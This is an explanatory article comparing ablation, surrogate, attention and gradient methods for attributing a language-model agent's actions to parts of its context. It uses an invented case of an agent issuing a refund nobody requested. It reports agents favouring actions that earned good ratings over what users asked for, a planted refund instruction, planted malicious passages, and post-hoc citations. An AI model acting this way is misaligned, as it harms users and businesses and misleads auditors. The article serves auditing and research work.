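# Ablation, attention and gradient methods for finding which parts of the context drove a language-model agent's action

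## What it means for part of the context to drive an agent's action

Context attribution scores each part of a language model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defined the task for generated answers, where the goal is to find which sentences of the supplied text led the model to write a given statement. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to agents, where the output is an action such as a tool call. An agent can finish a job without any visible error and still have acted for bad reasons. The log of the run contains all the text the agent was given, which may be many pages, but doesn't show which part led to the action.

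### What an agent's context contains

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes into the next call. The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything it should take into account has to be in the text the program sends, which is called the context. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) lists what the context commonly contains: general instructions, the available tools, the history of earlier turns, the results of earlier actions, material from long-term memory, and sometimes goals and plans. The program puts all this into messages, each with a role label (system, user, assistant or tool).

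Agent designs differ in how much of the model's earlier reasoning they keep in the context. Peleg Pelc and colleagues diagram versions of the same tool-using loop, including one that passes earlier reasoning back into the context and one that drops it, and report that this small change measurably affects performance. This choice also matters for attribution, because reasoning that stays in the context can influence the next action.

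Scoring the parts of a context requires first dividing it into segments, which are contiguous pieces that each receive one score. Qian and colleagues treat each observation or action as one segment, label it as user, thought, tool, observation or memory, and then split the important segments into sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences from the start. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web agents, splits at newlines and after punctuation, and merges any segment shorter than 24 non-whitespace characters into a neighbouring one. There is no correct segment size. A whole tool result may get a high score because of one line in it, and a sentence may get a low score because the next sentence repeats it.

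### How a model scores a recorded action

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the part of the call already written. Products of many numbers below one get tiny, so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

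log p(action | context) = log p(token 1 | context) + log p(token 2 | context, token 1) + …

Suppose, in an invented example, that a refund call has only three tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the function name, 0.99 to the order number and 0.99 to the amount. The whole call has a probability of 0.88 and a log-probability of about −0.13. Real calls are longer, and a long call can have a low probability even when each token's probability is close to 1. It is therefore more useful to compare scores of the same call under different contexts.

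*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* describes a procedure in which a program submits the context with the recorded text appended, gets back the log-probability of every token, and adds up those for the text being scored. The model does not have to generate any new text. To test a segment of the context, the program deletes it and scores the same text again. If the probabilities of the acting model, which chose the action, are unavailable, a different model can do the scoring as a proxy model.

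The analyst also has to decide which tokens count as part of the action. A tool call is structured text, with braces, quotation marks and field names that hardly vary between calls. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), which concerns predicting how well coding agents will perform after training, counts the function name, the arguments and any ordinary prose by the assistant. Its main measure leaves out the role labels and the wrapper around the call, and its preprocessing deletes the random identifiers that tool calls carry. If an attribution method counts the wrapper, removing context that only disrupts the model's formatting will look like a loss of support for the action.

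Many methods use log-odds in place of log-probability. The log-odds of an action with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and −3 to 0.05. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted their linear model to log-odds because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a sum of effects on probability could exceed 1. Here, an action score is the log-probability or log-odds that a model gives to the recorded action under some version of the context.

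Attention weights and gradients come from inside the model. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one token position draws on another while the model computes its output. For each position, the weights over all the tokens it can see add up to 1. A model has many attention heads in each of many layers, and each head has its own weights, so a single pair of tokens can have a thousand weights.

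The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The gradient of the action score with respect to that embedding measures, for each number, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number changed slightly.

### Driving an action and supporting it

A segment of the context drives an action if the action would have been less likely without it. This counterfactual definition uses likelihood because agents sample their actions. The same context can lead an agent to issue a refund on one run and send a tracking link on the next, so removing a segment will often change an action's probability without changing which action the agent takes.

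*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same test to the steps of a run. It resamples one step, lets the agent continue from there, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes changes. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call merely carries out the decision made in the previous step, though it is the step that stands out.

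Driving an action is different from justifying it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two ideas in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support the output, for instance because the output follows logically from them. Contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model in producing the output. They defined contributive attribution for training data, where the comparison is with a model trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to context, where the comparison takes far less compute because a passage can be left out of a prompt without retraining the model. Whether a source contributed to a sentence depends on the particular model that wrote it, whereas the same sources would corroborate the sentence whichever model wrote it.

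A passage can cause a statement without supporting it, or support it without causing it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a model that misreads a fact in its context and states something false. Nothing in the context supports the statement, yet the misread passage caused it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse case. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers "Berlin" from its training, then searches for a document that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in producing the answer. A model that had relied on the document would have printed the same answer and citation, so a reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the output.

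How common this is in question answering remains uncertain. Wallat and colleagues put it at up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They copied four words of the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that claim, asked the question again, and counted how often the citation moved to the altered passage. It moved for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two datasets built from Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on web data. The model and the scoring rule both changed, so these figures do not refute the 57%. The test shows citations following surface wording but does not establish which passage the answer came from. It is still a good reason not to take a model's citation as a record of what the model used, and Wallat and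 colleagues point to similar doubts about the reasoning that models write before they answer.

### What "without the segment" leaves open

The definition must also specify what happens to the rest of the context. Shah gives the example of a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. If the second step is held at its bad value, repairing the first prevents the failure, so the first looks fully responsible. The same is true of the second, so the two effects add up to about twice the total. If the other step is resampled as well, each step looks irrelevant. Shah's solution is the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps and here divides the credit equally. The opposite problem arises with redundancy, when either of two segments would have been enough alone.

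Removing a segment is also ambiguous because an agent's earlier messages themselves derive from what came before them, as Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) stress in *Tokengeist*. In one of their airline conversations, the agent claims that the customer's travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on the agent's earlier judgement about eligibility, which it based on the customer's stated health reason and an insurance field in a tool result. A method that scored the whole transcript in one pass gave its top score to the most recent tool result, a cancellation notice that contained nothing about eligibility. If someone deletes the health reason from the finished transcript, the model can still use the eligibility judgement, but if they rerun the conversation without the health reason, the agent may never reach that judgement. Both are reasonable readings of "without the segment",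 and they can give opposite answers.

Finally, the probability of the recorded text can fall even if the agent's action stays the same. Worledge and colleagues draw this distinction for training data, using the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If leaving out a source changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the original wording would be less probable, but the claim would be the same. An answer of "at least 3,000 kilometers" would change the claim. Likewise, if leaving out part of the context led an agent to issue the same refund with a differently worded reason, the score of the recorded call would fall even though the refund was the same.

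### An invented example: the unrequested refund

We invented the following case and its numbers so that we know the true influence of each context segment and can check methods against it. A customer writes to a shop about a late parcel, asking only where it is. The customer-service agent issues a refund. The agent's context has five segments.

| Letter | Segment | Content |
|---|---|---|
| P | Policy | Issue refunds only when the customer requests one |
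| U | User message | My parcel is late. Where is it? |
| M | Memory note | Past refunds earned excellent ratings |
| T | The agent's earlier thought | Refunds earn excellent ratings, so a refund would go down well here |
| R | Shipping record | In transit, three days late |

Each letter equals 1 if the segment is present and 0 if it is absent. The acting model's log-odds of issuing the refund are:

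−3 + 5 × (M or T) + U − P

The term (M or T) equals 1 if M, T or both are present. With the full context, the log-odds are −3 + 5 + 1 − 1 = 2, a probability of 0.88. An empty context leaves only the −3, a probability of 0.05.

The memory note (M) and the thought (T) carry the same message, and either is enough to supply the 5. The user's complaint pushes slightly towards a refund, and the policy pushes equally against it. The shipping record (R) does not appear in the formula, so it has no influence. An auditor looking for a justification would probably still pick R, since a late parcel is a respectable reason for a refund. R therefore supports the refund without driving it. M drives the refund, but good ratings for past refunds are no reason to refund this customer. The formula also treats T as text already in the context, so setting M to 0 does not set T to 0, even though the agent wrote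 T after reading M.

The scenario is based on an illustration by Qian and colleagues, and other research describes similar failures. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of agent memory, lists overgeneralising from earlier refund cases among its customer-service risks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a service agent that has come to associate refunds with positive feedback and offers them unasked. They also gave seven models stored histories of past actions and feedback, in 40 hand-made cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. They reported that in more than 60% of the cases, then-leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro repeated what had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business.

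### Four methods and two questions

Nobody has a formula for how each segment of the context influences a real model's action, so researchers try to estimate these influences with four kinds of method. Leave-one-out removes each segment on its own and scores it by how much the action score falls. The surrogate approach removes many random sets of segments and fits a sparse linear model that predicts the action score from which segments remain. Attention attribution scores a segment by the attention weight its tokens receive while the model generates the action. Gradient attribution scores a segment by how sensitive the action score is to small changes in its token embeddings.

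Leave-one-out and the surrogate both use ablation, removing or masking segments and measuring the action score again. They therefore test directly, though only partially, how the action would change without those segments. Attention weights and gradients are computed on the full context, so using them to infer the effect of removing a segment requires separate evidence.

One question is how often the methods agree. If they nearly always ranked the segments alike, the choice among them would depend on how much compute each takes. The other question is which method best predicts what the agent does after someone edits the context and runs it again. Agreement can't answer this, because methods can share a mistake. The shop in the example needs the answer before it changes anything. If it deletes the memory note or rewrites the policy, the agent will start afresh and write new thoughts, which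 aren't reflected in scores computed from the old transcript.

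## Leave-one-out: removing one segment at a time

Leave-one-out is the most direct way to check whether a segment drove an action. The analyst divides the context into segments and has the model score the recorded action with everything present. The analyst then removes one segment, has the model score the same action again, and subtracts the second score from the first. The segment goes back in before the next one comes out. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the score of a segment s as:

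LOO(s) = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without s)

A positive score means the segment made the action more likely, and a negative score means it made the action less likely. Because the recorded action stays fixed, the method measures how much its likelihood changes when a segment is removed, but not what the agent would have done instead. A context with n segments takes n + 1 scoring passes, though Liu and colleagues approximate the scores with less compute, as do Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*.

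### Dividing by the action's length

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, long actions have more room to lose support than short ones. Some researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens, T:

LOO per token(s) = [log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without s)] / T

*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to decide which tools an agent should keep. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it on a benchmark of 1,351 recorded agent runs.

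T is the same for every segment, so dividing by it doesn't change how the segments rank for a single action, but it does change comparisons between actions. Suppose removing a memory note lowers the log-probability of the tool's name by 4 and doesn't affect any other token. The undivided score is 4 however long the call is, while the score per token is 0.5 for a call of 8 tokens and 0.05 for a call of 80. The undivided score has the opposite problem. It is also 4 when a removal slightly disturbs the wording of a long message, lowering the log-probability of each of 80 tokens by 0.05. Zhang and colleagues average each tool's score over many answers, and without the division the long answers would dominate the average. An auditor who wants to flag every segment above some fixed score has to decide which of these distortions is worse.

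The undivided score has one mathematical advantage. Zhang and colleagues point out that its average over the outputs the model would sample given the full context equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the segment. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative. The score for one recorded action can still be negative, and the equality no longer holds after dividing by length.

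### What counts as removing a segment

The simplest way to remove text is to delete it, but this can make a sentence ungrammatical. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great". The analyst can instead put a fixed placeholder where the text was, but the model may never have seen that placeholder in such a position. A third option is to sample replacement text that fits what remains, which reads naturally but can restore the information the analyst meant to remove. In the refund example, a replacement for the memory note (M) that fits the agent's thought (T) would probably mention refunds and ratings again.

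Attention masking leaves the segment in place but stops later tokens from attending to it. The mask has to cover all later tokens, not just those of the action, because the tokens in between would otherwise carry its content to the action. Masking requires control over the model's internal computation, which public interfaces usually don't offer.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa, small models they had trained to classify text. They removed random tokens and measured how much accuracy fell, taking a smaller fall as a sign that the altered input was closer to what the model was trained on. Accuracy fell least with attention masking and a special mask token. Deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than attention masking,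 and setting the embeddings to zero lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token. It's unclear how well these results apply to agents, because BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained with the mask token, whereas the models behind most agents were trained to predict the next token. A placeholder such as "[removed]" may also affect those models as information in itself.

Removing a tool call but not its result leaves a malformed transcript. Chen and colleagues treat the call and its result as one segment. Zhang and colleagues also remove the two together, along with any repeated calls to the same tool. When an agent calls several tools in one message, they remove the whole message and all its results. In the runs they recorded on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, 24.9% of the messages that called tools called at least two different ones, so up to 44.1% of the resulting scores could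 include another tool's contribution.

Removing a tool's result may also invalidate the results of later tools. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model has to work out how much the value of 12 units of a product exceeds a prepayment of 960. A document search finds the unit price, another tool supplies an exchange rate, and a calculator returns 971.86. The model answers 11.86. When Zhang and colleagues remove the document search, they rerun the calculator without the price, which replaces its result in the context with an error message. The search then scores 2.555 per token, close to the calculator's 2.497.

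The model could have reached its answer by subtracting 960 from 971.86, without referring to the price. If Zhang and colleagues had deleted only the search result and left 971.86 in place, the search would probably have scored much lower. Their procedure includes the influence the price had through the calculator, while plain deletion measures only the price's direct influence on the answer. Rerunning the agent would also allow it to choose different tools.

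### Which part of the action to score

The analyst can score the whole call, the tool's name or a single argument. These are related by simple addition if the score is an undivided log-probability and the name comes first in the call:

LOO for the whole call = LOO for the tool's name + LOO for the rest, given the name

Suppose an agent refunds order 48213 and the order number appears in only one message. Removing that message will make the call very unlikely, because the model can't guess the number. The message will therefore get a high score for the whole call even if it had nothing to do with the decision to refund. Scoring only the tool's name avoids this. Scoring only the amount measures what led the agent to refund that much, taking the choice of tool as given, so a segment that persuaded the agent to issue a refund can score zero.

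The tool's name is usually the best target for the shop's question of why there was a refund at all. It works less well for an agent that does everything through one general tool, such as a code runner, because the decision is in the arguments. Zhang and colleagues use a different target on each of their three benchmarks: the whole answer, the last assistant message of a turn, and the first number in the final message.

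### Why leave-one-out misses the memory note

In the refund example, the log-odds of the refund with the full context are 2. Removing the segments gives these results:

| Removed | Log-odds without it | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| User message (U) | 1 | +1 |
| Policy (P) | 3 | −1 |
| Memory note (M) | 2 | 0 |
| Thought (T) | 2 | 0 |
| Shipping record (R) | 2 | 0 |
| M and T together | −3 | +5 |

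The last row shows that removing both M and T lowers the probability of a refund from 0.88 to 0.05. Removing either one alone has no effect because the other still contains the same message. The leave-one-out scores in the first five rows therefore wrongly suggest that the customer's complaint was the main driver and that the memory note mattered no more than the shipping record.

Zhang and colleagues define an interaction term that detects such pairs. With the other segments left in place, it is:

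interaction(M, T) = score with both − score with M only − score with T only + score with neither

Here that comes to 2 − 2 − 2 − 3 = −5. A negative value means that the segments can substitute for each other, and a positive value means that each adds more when the other is present. Once the analyst has the leave-one-out scores, each pair takes one more pass, so 50 segments need another 1,225 passes. Removing pairs still fails if the agent has written the same thought twice, because there are then three copies and removing any two leaves one behind.

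The same failure appears in real measurements. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested a filter on questions about visual documents. The filter masks each element of a page in turn, picks the one whose removal lowers the answer's likelihood most, and discards ambiguous cases. It kept 78 of 115 questions when the relevant fact appeared once, but only 11 of 30 when the fact was repeated. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used leave-one-out to judge where claims in generated answers came from. Across six models, the method scored between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same value from another source or from memory, so removing the source it used barely lowers the likelihood.

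Leave-one-out also fails under redundancy when it removes whole agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing one agent changes little because its clone still does the same work.

This problem is much smaller in some contexts. Liu and colleagues removed whole paragraphs from the contexts of HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the fall each removal caused and the sum of the scores of the paragraph's sentences. If sentences had often duplicated each other within a paragraph, the sums would have been too low. But a correlation over all paragraphs can be high despite a few large discrepancies, and the test doesn't cover copies in different paragraphs. Agents' contexts probably have more duplication, since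 agents tend to restate what they have read before they act on it.

Whether the zero for M is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the shop deletes M from this transcript and leaves T, the refund stays exactly as likely, so zero is correct as a measure of deleting M alone. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats this behaviour as desirable and proposes a method that credits a segment only with what the rest of the context can't supply. By that standard, neither M nor T gets credit. That is reasonable for finding text that is safe to delete, but it doesn't help a shop find out where the refund came from. The shop could combine M and T into one segment, which would score 5, but it would first have to notice that they contain the same information.

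### Prefix gain

Qian and colleagues avoid this problem for whole messages by adding segments in their original order. The prefix gain of segment i is the rise in the action's score when that segment joins the ones before it:

gain(i) = log p(action | segments 1 to i) − log p(action | segments 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the refund segments arrived in the order P, U, M, T, R. The log-odds start at −3 with an empty context, fall to −4 with the policy, return to −3 with the user message and rise to 2 with the memory note. They stay at 2 for the thought and the shipping record. The prefix gains are therefore −1 for P, +1 for U, +5 for M and 0 for T and R. These gains add up to 5, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to zero. The gains cover the full change from −3 to 2 because each step starts where the previous one ended.

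The rankings differ because each method measures a segment's effect against different surrounding text. Prefix gain leaves out everything after the segment, so the first of two copies gets all the credit. Leave-one-out removes only the segment itself, so the other copy remains and neither gets any credit.

The methods also disagree when two segments have an effect only together. For example, a policy might allow refunds for parcels at least four days late, and a later record might show a parcel five days late. If neither has an effect alone, prefix gain attributes the whole effect to the record because it came second, while leave-one-out attributes the whole effect to each segment. Chen and colleagues found that each method did better than the other on some kinds of agent action.

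Prefix gain is useful for finding where support for an action first appeared, and it gives the right answer in the refund example. But it also requires scoring the action at points where no agent would have taken it. A refund call right after the policy is unlikely because no customer has been mentioned yet, which is unrelated to the decision to give a refund. The first message to mention the customer and the order may then get a large gain just because the call now makes sense.

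### Drop and Hold

After prefix gain has picked out an important message, Qian and colleagues score its sentences with two quantities, Drop and Hold. These come from Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, who used them to check whether a model had cited the right sentences. Drop measures whether a sentence is necessary, and Hold measures whether it is sufficient:

Drop(s) = log p(action | prefix) − log p(action | prefix without s)

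Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | prefix)

For Qian and colleagues, the prefix runs from the start of the context to the end of the chosen message. Drop is therefore leave-one-out on a shortened context. The sum is simpler than its parts because, as Chuang and colleagues note, the score of the unmodified context cancels out:

Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | prefix without s)

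If the memory note is a single sentence, its prefix is P, U and M, with log-odds of 2. Removing M lowers the log-odds to −3, so Drop is 5. M alone also gives log-odds of 2, so Hold is 0 and their sum is 5. Drop detects the memory note only because the context is cut off before T.

Hold helps even without the cut. With all five segments in the context, the sums are 0 for M and T, −3 for U, −5 for R and −7 for P. M and T rank first because either one alone makes the refund as likely as the full context does. The user message, which leave-one-out ranked first, has little effect on its own.

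Hold underrates sentences that depend on the surrounding text. "Yes, go ahead" may settle whether an agent acts, but it gives almost no support to a particular tool call if the model can't see what the customer agreed to. Chuang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the user's question and the earlier part of the response. Qian and colleagues' formula keeps only the sentence, which also leaves the model with an input very unlike a normal agent context.

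### Contexts with a hole in them

Any method that removes text might lower the model's score because the input is unusual, whatever the missing text contained. The model learned from complete inputs, and a context with text missing may be unlike them. Hase and colleagues trace the clearest version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who said that a drop in performance could come from the change in the input distribution or from the loss of information, and that it is hard to tell which.

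Hase and colleagues did not accept the argument in that form. They replied that, for a single trained model, removing part of the input is unambiguously what changed the prediction. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been normal during training is asking about a different model. They thought the main problem was how people interpret the scores. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned about the text, but on unfamiliar inputs the output can depend on accidents such as the random numbers that initialised training. When that happens, the score correctly describes the model's behaviour but misleads people about what it learned.

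They addressed this by training the models on damaged inputs as well as complete ones. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on damaged inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Retraining is of little use for explaining an agent's past action, because the retrained model is not the model that acted.

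Leave-one-out on whole segments is also a milder intervention than the ones Hase and colleagues tested, which removed between 20% and 80% of the tokens at random. A conversation with one message missing usually still reads as a conversation, unless the rest of the input depends on the missing part. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* points out that removing the question disrupts the output regardless of the evidence, so most of the attribution can go to the question. Researchers often exempt such parts from removal. Hase and colleagues never removed the question, and Zhang and colleagues leave the tool descriptions in place.

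Removing irrelevant segments shows roughly how large the remaining disturbance is. In Zhang and colleagues' currency example, the context also contained the output of a decoy tool called TorqueIndex, a bare "79.50" that was irrelevant to the question. Removing it lowered the answer's score by 1.125 per token, almost half as much as removing the calculator. On three other requests of the same type, the decoy's leave-one-out score was close to zero. Its average over all four was 0.236, compared with more than 2.2 for each of the tools that the task required. Averaging reduced the noise there, but an auditor explaining a single refund has only one action to score. To interpret a leave-one-out score of 1, the auditor needs to know what irrelevant segments score in the same context.

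## Sparse linear models fitted over random removals

Leave-one-out gives the memory note (M) and the agent's thought (T) a score of zero each because it always leaves one of them in place. Testing every combination of removals would show their joint effect, but 50 segments have about a thousand trillion combinations. The surrogate approach tests a small random sample of combinations and fits a simple model to predict the results of the rest. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) did this to explain classifier predictions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to language-model contexts with ContextCite.

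### How ContextCite computes its scores

ContextCite keeps the question and the recorded response fixed and varies only the supplied context. It has five steps:

1. Divide the context into d segments and draw a presence vector v, a list of d ones and zeros in which each segment has a one-half chance of being kept.
2. Delete the segments marked zero and have the model compute the probability p of the original response.
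3. Convert that probability to log-odds, y.
4. Repeat this n times and fit a linear model that predicts y from v.
5. Read the weight of each segment as its score.

The linear model has an intercept b and one weight w for each segment:

predicted y = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit it with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. In the version they use, from the software library scikit-learn, LASSO finds the intercept and weights that minimise:

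(1/2n) × Σ (measured y − predicted y)² + λ × Σ |w|

The left-hand sum runs over the n removals and the right-hand sum over the d weights. The constant λ, which they set to 0.01, determines how much a weight must improve the predictions to offset its penalty. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it sets many small weights to exactly zero, whereas a penalty on squared weights would only shrink them. A model with mostly zero weights is called sparse.

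The analyst can reuse the same removals to explain different parts of the response. For a tool call, the passes that score the whole call also give the probabilities of the tool's name and of each argument, so explaining one of these parts only requires another regression, which takes little compute.

### Why 32 removals can be enough for 98 sentences

In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica with a context of 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the surrogate to just 32 removals. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors with no penalty, has no unique solution here, because 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights and an intercept. Many sets of weights would fit the measurements perfectly, but most would predict new removals badly. LASSO resolves this by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values, which usually leaves only a few weights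 that aren't zero.

A sparse linear model works if the response depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had most of the effect. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, according to whether the context had both sentences, neither, only the first or only the second. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear model fitted well.

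Cohen-Wang and colleagues also appeal to a theorem from statistics that says the number of removals needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of segments in the context and k is the number that matter. Doubling the context from 98 sentences to 196 raises log d by only about 15%, while doubling k doubles the number of removals needed. The theorem applies because segments are removed independently, so no two consistently appear together, which would make their effects hard to separate. The figure of 32 removals comes from their experiments, since the theorem gives only the rate of growth. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also relies on only a few sources mattering when it fits a sparse linear model with fewer removals than sources.

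However, the evidence for sparsity may understate how many sentences a response depends on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two. Under this leave-one-out test, both sentences in a redundant pair would count as irrelevant.

### The refund example

The refund example has five segments and so only 32 possible presence vectors, few enough to measure all of them. An ordinary least-squares fit over the full set gives:

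predicted log-odds = −1.75 + 2.5M + 2.5T + U − P + 0R

The user message (U), the policy (P) and the shipping record (R) get weights equal to their true effects because the refund formula adds them. The weights for M and T come from fitting a linear function to the "M or T" term. With equal numbers of all four combinations, each weight is the difference between the average with the segment and the average without it. When M is present, the term always contributes 5. When M is absent, it contributes 5 in the half of cases where T is present and 0 in the other half, an average of 2.5. M's weight is therefore 2.5, and by symmetry so is T's.

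The table compares what each method predicts for different removals. For removals of several segments, the prediction is the sum of their scores.

| Removed | True fall in log-odds | Leave-one-out predicts | Linear surrogate predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| M and T | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| U | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The surrogate correctly ranks M and T first and predicts the effect of deleting both, but it wrongly predicts that deleting M alone will remove half of their combined support for the refund. Leave-one-out makes the opposite mistake.

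Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking a surrogate by holding back some of the removals and seeing how well it predicts their results. This check is sensible, but it might not catch the error here. The linear fit explains about 70% of the variance over all 32 contexts, even though it is wrong about the edit the shop is most likely to try first.

The LASSO penalty would make little difference at the usual setting of λ = 0.01. With all 32 contexts measured, it moves each weight towards zero by 4λ, or 0.04, which leaves M and T at 2.46, U at 0.96 and P at −0.96. If λ were 0.25, M and T would fall to 1.5 and the weights for U and P would be exactly zero. M and T would still rank highest, but the analyst would not see that the policy had counted against the refund. With a small random sample instead of all 32 contexts, the weights for M and T would differ somewhat by chance, and an auditor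 could mistake that difference for a real one.

The result also depends on treating T as a removable segment. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that ContextCite can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier statement in the same response. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, removing the birth date from the context may not affect the second statement, because the age follows from the first. An analyst would have the same problem if they treated T, the agent's thought, as the fixed start of its response. T would then be present in every sample, so removing M would make no difference and the surrogate would give M a weight of zero.

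### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Shah uses to divide credit between the steps of a run, is another way to average a segment's effect. It measures how much the action score rises when the segment is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the segments one at a time to an empty context. Prefix gain uses only the order in which the segments actually arrived.

In the refund example, M adds 5 when it comes before T, which happens in half the orders, and adds nothing otherwise. Its Shapley value is therefore 2.5, the same as its weight in the surrogate, and the other segments' values match too. They match only because the example has just two copies. A least-squares weight is a Banzhaf value, which averages equally over all combinations of the other segments. Most combinations include about half of the other segments, so these dominate the average. The Shapley value instead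 gives equal total weight to each possible number of other segments.

Suppose the agent had written its thought twice, so that three segments each supply the 5. Each one comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1.67. But the other two are both missing from only a quarter of the combinations, so each least-squares weight is 1.25. The weights now predict a fall of 3.75 when all three are removed, but the actual fall is 5. With ten copies, each Shapley value is 0.5 and each least-squares weight is about 0.01, small enough for LASSO to set to zero. The surrogate can therefore handle more redundancy than leave-one-out, but with enough copies it fails in the same way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information.

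Kernel SHAP gets Shapley values from a linear regression by giving extra weight to contexts that are nearly full or nearly empty. With five segments, a context that keeps one or four of them counts three times as much as a context that keeps two or three. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on their tasks and found that their equal weighting identified more influential sources, particularly with few removals, despite the Shapley value's mathematical properties.

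### TracLLM's search over groups

Shapley values usually have to be estimated from a sample of orders, and each order takes about as many scoring passes as there are segments. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of passes for long contexts by scoring groups of segments first. The analyst chooses K, the number of segments to find. TracLLM splits the context in half repeatedly until it has more than K groups. It then scores every group, keeps the K with the highest scores, halves each of those, and repeats until each remaining group is a single segment.

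With 200 passages and K = 5, the search begins with eight groups of 25. After that it never compares more than ten groups, and it takes six rounds of scoring to reach single passages. Any attribution method can score the groups, but Wang and colleagues mainly use Shapley values estimated from random orders.

They also change how TracLLM averages these estimates. A passage may add a lot in the few orders where its partner was added first and almost nothing in the rest, so they average only the largest gains, for instance the top 20%. Applied to the log-odds in the refund example, this would raise the scores of M and T from 2.5 to 5 each. M and T would stand out more, but their scores would add up to twice their joint effect. These scores would work for finding suspicious passages but not for predicting the size of an edit's effect.

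Wang and colleagues prove that, if K is large enough, the search finds every responsible segment in two idealised situations, one where the output appears only if a whole set of segments is present and one where any member of the set is enough. The proof does not cover contexts in which some segments make the action less likely. In the refund example, if U and P fell into the same group, their effects would cancel, the group would score zero, and the search could discard U without examining it alone.

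In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues planted malicious text in documents and measured what share of the passages each method picked were malicious. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, TracLLM scored 94%, ContextCite with 500 removals scored 72%, and leave-one-out scored 17%. The test was hard for leave-one-out because the same malicious instruction was inserted five times. A much simpler baseline, which gives the model each passage alone and measures the probability of the output, found the test easy. It also scored 94%, and took about 4 seconds per output compared with 404 for TracLLM. Scoring passages alone does badly only when the output needs several of them together, so the advantage of TracLLM's group search depends on how common such cases are. On three sets of questions with false documents added to the search results, TracLLM beat the simple baseline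 by two or three percentage points.

### Removing half of an agent's transcript

Random removals disrupt an agent's transcript more than a set of retrieved documents. Qian and colleagues make the general point that attribution for retrieved documents can treat the context as a flat set, whereas an agent's tool calls, memory updates and reasoning have a causal order. ContextCite's sampling does not take this order into account.

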